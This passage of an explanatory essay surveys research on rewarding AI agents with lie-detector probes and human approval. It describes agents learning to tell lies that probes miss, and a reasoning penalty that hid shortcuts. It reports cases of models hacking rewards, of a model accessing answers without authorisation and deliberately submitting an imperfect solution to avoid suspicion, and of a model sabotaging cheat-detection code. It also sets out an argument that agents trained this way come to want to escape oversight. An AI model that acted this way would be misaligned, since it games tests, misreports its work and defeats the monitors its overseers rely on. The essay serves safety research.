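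Cundy and Gleave trained agents on these labels by two methods. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes several answers to each question and a reward model scores them against each other. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment method that trains the agent without having it try out its own answers.

With reinforcement learning, how often agents lied depended sharply on the share of lies the probe caught. An agent trained with a probe that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers. When the probe caught less than about 75%, agents lied more than 85% of the time, and one agent whose probe caught 57% lied in 93% of its answers. Agents trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

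The values in the simulation show what the reinforcement learning agents must have learned. If the probe catches a lie with probability d, lying earns on average

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

and the truth earns 1. An agent that lied indiscriminately would therefore gain from lying only if the probe caught less than a third of its lies. At d = 0.7 the average lie earns −0.1. Agents lied anyway at detection rates near that level because their lies were not average ones. They had learned which lies escape, and the probe missed nearly all of them. DPO agents got no feedback on their own attempts, which is probably why they mostly failed to learn this.

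The probe only helped label answers written in advance and never read the activations of the agent in training, so the evasion happened entirely in the text. Goodfire's main protection, a frozen copy, doesn't prevent this kind of evasion.

With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, raising the KL penalty brought lying down towards zero, while at low penalties the agent told undetected lies about 90% of the time, in increasingly formulaic language. The probe caught about 68% of lies when its alarm threshold was set to wrongly flag one honest answer in 1,000, and about 91% when it was set to flag one in 100. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms could therefore determine whether the agent became mostly deceptive or mostly honest.

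When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that reproduced the simulated values more closely, agents generally lied more at a given detection rate, presumably because the model also reproduced the probe's blind spots more closely. With overoptimisation, one would expect a more accurate proxy to be safer, but here the target itself rewards undetected lies.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in labelling only if they catch more than 90% of lies. They also recommend combining them with a training method that explores little, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. The probe used in training was still somewhat useful as a monitor. Many answers from the agent that lied 93% of the time scored just below the alarm threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

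The experiment used simulated labellers, one dataset, and a model that had already learned to be fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave are also unsure what would happen with much larger models. Probes tend to detect lies better in larger models, but a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn where the probe fails.

### Three outcomes in a coding task

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same organisation and tests a probe as part of the reward. Earlier work on whether agents learn to evade probes rewarded harmful output directly, which left agents almost no way to succeed except evasion. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted cheating to arise naturally, so their agent writes a short program with access to the test that will score it. The agent can solve the problem or hardcode the expected result, which passes the test without solving the problem. A deception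 probe adds a penalty to the reward.

They sort the trained agents into an honest class and two deceptive ones. In "obfuscated activations", the agent's internal representations have changed so that its deception no longer triggers the probe. In an "obfuscated policy", the text itself doesn't trigger it. Running the agent's text through the original model separates the two:

| Outcome | Text | Probe on the trained agent | Probe on the original model |
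| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | Silent | Silent |
| Obfuscated activations | Deceptive | Silent | Responds |
| Obfuscated policy | Deceptive | Silent | Silent |

Surprisingly, activations drifted away from the probe whether or not there was a penalty. In one version of the task, where hardcoding earned the most, general deception probes initially ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one about 99% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward, that figure fell to between 38% and 66%, where 50% is chance. The agents also became more willing to defend hardcoding, endorsing it as acceptable in 45–65% of their responses after training, up from 10–40% before.

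A probe may therefore stop working even if the developer never uses it in training. But a new probe trained on examples from this task still detected hardcoding perfectly, so the activations still contained the information.

The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies, as expected from the missing term in the policy gradient. A large probe penalty and a large KL penalty pushed agents towards honesty instead. For all four models in the study, when both penalties were high enough, agents were honest and passed as many tests as agents that had no incentive to cheat. In the conference version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues write that such settings "reliably yield honest policies".

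The probe penalty can't do this alone, because by the end of training the text of deceptive agents often scored lower on the probe than honest text did. For the summariser, such text would be an overclaiming draft with a score below 0.1, which no value of λ can make unattractive. The KL penalty helps because an honest model seldom writes such text. Suppose the original model writes it once for every 10,000 honest answers, and its reward is 1 higher than that of an honest answer. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of such text by e^(1/β), so the agent would write it about 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2 and about 69% of the time at β = 0.1. The result depends heavily on the KL penalty, which Lambert reports is now left out of many training runs on verifiable rewards.

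*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) further supports probe penalties. The agent in this study solved programming problems and had access to the code that evaluated it. A penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy stopped the cheating in every run and worked better than an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to early signs of cheating as well as to the cheating itself, but they also found signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

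### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is another way to see what an agent is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

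If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the number of shortcuts had grown.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to the passage and notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. That might make them quicker to stop verbalizing under such a penalty, though nobody has tested this.

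Training on written reasoning may be worse than training on activations. People can read written reasoning directly, so they lose more when it becomes unreliable. And if the agent starts planning shortcuts without writing them down, no monitor that reads the text can find those plans, whereas designers can fit a new probe when activations change, as Taufeeque and colleagues did.

### Whether to train on internals at all

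Critics of probe rewards often call them "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Their rule is that developers should never train a model on the output of a tool they use to inspect it. Optimisation will eventually exploit the tool's errors, and developers may not notice, because the tool will show no problem. Critics used the phrase again in 2026, when Goodfire announced Silico, a platform for training models, and described using the platform to reproduce its earlier work on hallucinations.

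The critics argue that the policy gradient doesn't remove the danger, because reinforcement learning is designed to maximise rewards that have no usable gradient. It can still teach the agent to lie undetected, only more slowly. If one sampled answer in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, a training run that samples a million answers will contain about 100 such lies and reinforce each one. The critics add that the encouraging experiments were short, while the labs keep lengthening their reinforcement learning runs.

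This is a strong argument against complacency about text, and Cundy and Gleave's results support it, but it is weaker as an argument about hidden representations. A network's activations can change while its text stays the same, and a penalty that only weights outputs does not consistently push towards such changes. The distinction matters in practice because other monitors and human readers can still examine evasive text, and the kinds researchers have found so far were fairly easy for a reader to recognise.

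Others would allow training on internals if developers hold back other measures for checking the result and don't train on anything similar to those. They argue that every attempt to train for honesty uses some imperfect measure, and that a measure based on activations isn't obviously worse than one based on a doctor's approval. For instance, developers could reserve probes that read other layers or were trained on other data, and retrain these probes as the agent changes.

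It is hard to know which measures are similar. If two monitors each miss 10% of lies, 1% of lies get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they have the same blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in an ensemble can share a weakness, but there is little evidence yet on how much this applies to probes.

A third view is that the answer depends on whether the agent could change the feature that the probe reads without damaging its own ability to think, and on how much it would gain by trying. To write a true correction, Goodfire's agent probably needs the same knowledge of the facts that the probes read, so scrambling that knowledge would lower its reward. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector depended partly on how answers were phrased, which an agent can change with almost no damage to its abilities.

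By this standard, a probe for factual errors is a much safer reward than a probe for something such as plans to avoid being shut down. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so the incentive to make such plans would persist however often they were penalised. People who hold this view can accept probe rewards in principle, but they would expect developers to explain beforehand why the feature will withstand training better than the misbehaviour it is meant to detect. Few developers can do so at present, so in practice this position is close to the critics'.

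The experiments support allowing probes as rewards under certain conditions more than they support a complete ban. Whether agents became honest or deceptive depended on things that developers can measure or choose, such as the probe's detection rate and the strength of the KL penalty. But in these experiments, developers could check whether an agent was lying by using known facts, visible test cases or background information. The conditions are hardest to verify in tasks where nobody has such an independent check, which is also where a probe would be most valuable.

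## What an agent trained on approval learns to want

After training, an agent acts on whatever it has learned to want, which its rewards only partly determine. Approval doesn't single out one aim, because several aims earn the same approval from anyone who can check the work.

### Four aims with one score

The doctor who rates research summaries could end up with an assistant that has any of these aims:

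| The assistant's aim | She can check the summary | She can't check it | Nobody will rate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do good work | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Seem to do good work | Accurate | Whatever looks most careful | Whatever looks most careful |
| Get high scores | Accurate | Whatever she will score highest | No reason to try |
| Avoid getting caught | Accurate | Cuts corners she won't notice | Cuts corners anywhere |

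If she checks every summary during training, all four aims earn the same reward. Summaries she can't check would reveal differences between the aims, but only to somebody who knows what the paper found.

Researchers have studied the third aim most. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model may value the score for itself, or want a good score to protect some other aim from retraining. In the second case, it has no reason to keep pleasing graders that can no longer affect it.

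Reward-seeking is different from specification gaming. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses the boat that circled for points as an example of gaming without reward-seeking, since the boat had no concept of reward. A model might also seek reward without gaming, behaving as its designers intended but for the wrong reason. For example, it might avoid hardcoding test answers only because it expects a grader to notice.

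### The argument from undetected lies

Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that training on visible behaviour will eventually produce the fourth aim in a dangerous form. By scheming he means pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for chances to do something terrible. The argument has four steps:

1. With a behaviour-based reward, punishing lies amounts to punishing detected lies.
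2. Detection is never perfect, so some lies and broken rules earn reward during training.
3. The rewards therefore support "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. The agent learns the second and comes to see undetected violations as good.
4. The lesson spreads from trivial violations to grave ones. If the agent were sure that nobody would find out, it would like to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there.

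An outside copy of itself would help an agent with almost any aim. An agent that wants to win video games could have its copy buy computing power, and one that wants to write a great scientific paper could have its copy hire ghostwriters. Byrnes admits that this shows only that the strategy would work, and that training often fails to find such strategies.

He also limits the claim to what the agent wants to do. A small child who enjoys being high up on a play structure may want to go to outer space. His parents can easily stop him from going, but they could have prevented him from wanting to only by keeping him off every hill and tree.

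Some arithmetic shows why harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an honest summary earns 1, an undetected exaggeration earns 1.5 and a detected one costs P. If the doctor detects the exaggeration with probability d, it pays whenever

$$1.5(1-d) - Pd > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d < \frac{0.5}{1.5+P}$$

When P is 1, exaggerating increases the agent's expected reward if the chance of detection is below 20%. Raising P to 8.5 lowers that cutoff to 5%. Fewer exaggerations are then worthwhile, but the agent gains more from being able to tell which ones are unlikely to be detected.

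### Where the argument is weakest

The first step is true by definition for behaviour-based rewards. Designers could avoid it by also rewarding what happens inside the agent, as the experiments with probes try to do. A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that the agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too. Byrnes partly agreed, and thinks some rewards based on the agent's internals, such as curiosity bonuses, have the same problem.

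Another commenter objected to the second step, arguing that AI systems that help with oversight only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. For example, if every exaggeration has a 50% chance of detection, exaggerating earns 0.25 on average and the agent learns to be honest, even though half of its lies succeed. The danger comes from lies whose chance of detection the agent can predict. Cundy and Gleave's agents learned to predict this for a fixed lie detector, so the objection is strongest when the overseers keep improving. Byrnes accepted that good AI overseers might keep an agent from drifting far towards scheming, and rewrote part of his essay. He still thinks that occasional successes would teach the agent to want more of them.

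Agents easily learn exceptions to a rule when the exceptions earn reward. Byrnes's example is a program that learns to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. This counts against one objection to the third step, which is that learning favours simple rules and "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception.

Designers could also set traps by staging opportunities to misbehave and punishing the agent whenever it takes one. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they change what an agent wants, because punishment would teach it to recognise traps instead. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gates.

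The prison example assumes an agent that already enjoys getting away with things, but the dispute is about whether training produces such an agent. Prisoners want freedom before anyone punishes them for trying to escape, while an agent early in training may not have any such desire yet. Penalties at that stage could affect which desires form.

The fourth step has the least support. The commenter who defended AI overseers also pointed out that rewards depend on what an agent did over a limited period. A plan to gain power earns reward only if it succeeds within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that people make plans that extend far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period to grow to years anyway, because many valuable tasks take that long.

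Another objection is that developers already train chatbots on human approval, and the chatbots don't appear to want to launch coups. Byrnes says this is because RLHF is a weak form of reinforcement learning. Most of a chatbot's abilities come from pretraining, and developers limit how far RLHF can change the model. His argument is mainly about future AI that learns and plans somewhat like the brain. He applies it to language models only if their abilities come to depend mostly on reinforcement learning, and says that for models trained on verifiable rewards the prediction is "not obviously an outlandish idea".

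The same commenter thought the conclusion should be "way more measured", closer to "this might happen" than to "this is doomed". That seems right. Even someone who gave each of the last three steps an 80% chance, given the steps before it, would give the conclusion only about a 51% chance, though that is still alarming.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner questioned a common and more basic assumption, that a reinforcement learning agent must want reward. In the policy gradient, reward only sets how much each update strengthens the computations that produced an action. The agent need not observe the reward or know that it exists.

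*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example, credited to Turner, in which a robot rewarded for picking up rubbish might develop the rule "if the rubbish detector responds near the centre of view, grab". The rule refers to rubbish, not reward, so a robot with thousands of such rules could collect a great deal of reward without ever aiming at it.

This is a good objection to the assumption that training must produce the third aim in the table. It weakens the argument about undetected lies less, because training could strengthen the pattern "exaggerate when the doctor is in a hurry", which doesn't mention reward either. Turner's point does make the fourth step harder, since training can't directly strengthen a serious violation that the agent has never attempted. Byrnes has to rely on the agent generalising from smaller violations.

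If reward strengthens existing patterns, an agent's aims depend heavily on the patterns it has when reinforcement learning begins. Language models begin with many, because they have learned from human writing to imitate people, including honest ones. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which would help a model that starts out honest stay honest.

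The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour after training on example answers predicted its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically. The developers made better predictions by combining a behaviour's initial frequency with how much reward it gained, an idea they took from population genetics. A similar equation for the reward itself, fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

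They used such predictions to reduce faults like unnecessary formatting, which anyone can see and count. This doesn't show whether the method works for an aim that a model hides.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that strong reinforcement learning does more than choose among human-like characters learned in pretraining. Its main evidence is that models' written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under enough training pressure. This fits Byrnes's worry about reinforcement learning taking up more of training. Aims inherited from pretraining therefore help make today's models safer, but this effect may weaken as training continues.

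### Setting the grader against everyone else

Researchers can find out which aim a model has only in a situation where the aims lead to different actions. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such situations by changing what models believed about their graders.

They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the users, preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round. Let p be how often a model uses the style after reading that the grader prefers it, and q how often it does so after reading that the other authority prefers it. The result is the difference in log-odds:

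$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents describe what each authority wants but not how AI models behave, so a model can't simply copy behaviour from them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. They also had to describe two authorities at once, because when documents mentioned only one, models tended to assume that the others agreed with it.

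The method worked fairly well on models trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

The researchers then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with someone else. This increase was clear on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two. Results changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

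A further test replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

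In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behavior. Believing that the grader wanted honesty lowered the rate to 9%. Developers who saw only that result might conclude that they had an honest model. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

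Models trained to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader. For one choice of code style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These experiments measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show whether it values the score for its own sake. Siding openly with a grader on code style also falls far short of scheming. The o3 results come from a single training run without the safety training that a released model would get. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find it.

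Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in other companies' models. In one case, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the fourth aim in the table, although one case is weak evidence of how common such reasoning is. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

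### When cheating spreads

Some experimental evidence supports the step from small violations to serious ones. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave on unrelated tests. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and pretended to have better aims than it did. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Ordinary approval training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

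Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misbehaviour, and safety training on more varied tasks also helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

The model earned reward for much the same cheating in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its designers' wishes learns that it is the kind of agent that does such things, while a model that cheats with permission does not. The result supports Byrnes's fourth step, since rewarded violations did spread to worse ones. It also shows that the spread depends on how the model interprets the violation, which designers can influence.

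The researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Højmark's paper cites later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable generalisation. Designers also have to know roughly which violations to permit, and nobody would want to tell a powerful agent that deceiving its overseers is fine.

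### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

More varied training, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, could make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

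A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader wants. Each update multiplies the strength of whatever it reinforces by e^0.02, or about 1.02. Reasoning about the grader starts a million times weaker than each habit, and each approach can get at most 1,000 updates.

With one environment, the habit and reasoning about the grader each get 1,000 updates, so reasoning about the grader stays a million times weaker. With two environments, each habit gets 500 updates, but reasoning about the grader still gets 1,000 because every environment reinforces it, and it ends up about 45 times weaker than either habit. With ten environments, each habit gets only 100 updates. Reasoning about the grader then gains a factor of e^18, about 66 million, relative to each habit and ends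 up about 66 times as strong.

An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that this requires updates in one environment to carry over to others. The commenter also saw another advantage for reward-seeking, since a model that thinks explicitly about reward may find good strategies faster.

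"Do what the user is asking for" is as general a strategy as reward-seeking, and in language models it is probably much more common before reinforcement learning begins. Reward-seeking earns more than this strategy only where the grader is wrong, so the theory gives designers another reason to fix faulty rewards before adding more environments. It doesn't show that current training is varied enough, or faulty enough, for reward-seeking to become the main strategy.

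### Pride in people

Many people are honest even when they are sure nobody will find out. They grew up with praise and blame from others who couldn't read their minds, so it seems they should have learned only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes has tried to explain why they became honest instead.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes proposes that the brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when someone seems pleased with them and bad when someone seems displeased. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but it generalises to situations where the other person is absent and their reaction is only imagined. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day in most people, and that it produces pride in following social norms as well as less admirable things, such as status-seeking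 and dodging blame.

The imagined cases matter most for Byrnes's argument because they make the reward internals-based, meaning that it responds to a person's thoughts, including plans the person hasn't carried out. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice that it has followed a rule. He expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following rules, and to pursue that ruthlessly.

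He illustrates the difference with a man called Alex, who greatly admires Hugh and would love his approval. Hugh values honesty, so Alex could impress the real Hugh by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh's reaction, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan immediately feels bad, so Alex drops it. The imagined Hugh judges plans before Alex acts, much as the overseer of an approval-directed agent is supposed to, and can't be fooled because he knows everything Alex is thinking.

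Approval Reward would also help explain how people carry out long plans. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never received the rewards of being one. Byrnes thinks she keeps going mostly because of the pride she feels now, when she tells her friends about the plan or imagines telling them.

Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a circuit around small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but he calls his account a sketch, and the cell groups are hypothetical. The everyday behaviour is familiar, but other explanations might fit it, such as childhood habits or a general fear of punishment. If the circuit doesn't exist, people are still evidence that a mind can care about honesty when nobody is watching, but designers would lose their best clue about how to build such a mind.

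### Building something similar

Language models already behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and Byrnes thinks this is because they learned from people. He takes no position on whether it will last. An agent that learns mainly by reinforcement learning would have no such reward unless programmers coded it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists what they would need:

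- The agent must have concepts of human emotions that its reward function can find, perhaps because designers have located them with interpretability tools.
- It must use those concepts when it thinks about people, which may require rewarding it for paying attention to them.
- Those thoughts must produce reward, both when a person approves of the agent and when the agent imagines that they would.

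Designers could choose whom the agent admires and leave out the pleasure that humans take in an enemy's suffering. Byrnes would add a "Sympathy Reward" for other people's happiness, but he thinks this reward alone might lead a powerful agent to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The pride that comes from Approval Reward is meant to prevent this, because an agent proud of respecting people's wishes would reject the plan.

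By 2026, Byrnes had serious doubts about whether pride would develop as he hoped. Suppose an agent admires Hugh and wants his approval. Hugh sometimes approves of honest acts and sometimes of other things. Because his approval is what these cases have in common, the agent may learn to aim at coming across well to Hugh. Byrnes also expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than honesty, because Hugh reacts to it immediately. The agent would then want to seem honest rather than be honest, which is the result designers were trying to avoid.

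Byrnes is more hopeful about pride that starts from something the agent already enjoys. A man who loves wine tends to admire other people who love it, and then becomes proud of his own expertise. An agent that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding things might likewise come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way. He admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar, and that it looks convoluted as an engineering plan. He is also unsure about one of the mechanisms that would connect enjoyment to pride.

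Byrnes's other main doubt is that human honesty may depend on a balance of power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. If that picture is what keeps people honest, it works only because others have some chance of catching them. A superintelligent agent could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, and nothing would then keep it from lying.

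Byrnes argued both sides of this. Against the worry, he noticed that he hates getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. He concluded that he mostly cares about being honest and correct, and that fear of exposure is secondary. He also cited Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

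Both points are weak evidence, because introspection is a poor guide to why people behave well, and even Lee depended on millions of people who could have resisted him. Byrnes tentatively thinks that some good motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they formed in the right way. He thinks the more promising way is for pride to grow out of enjoyment.
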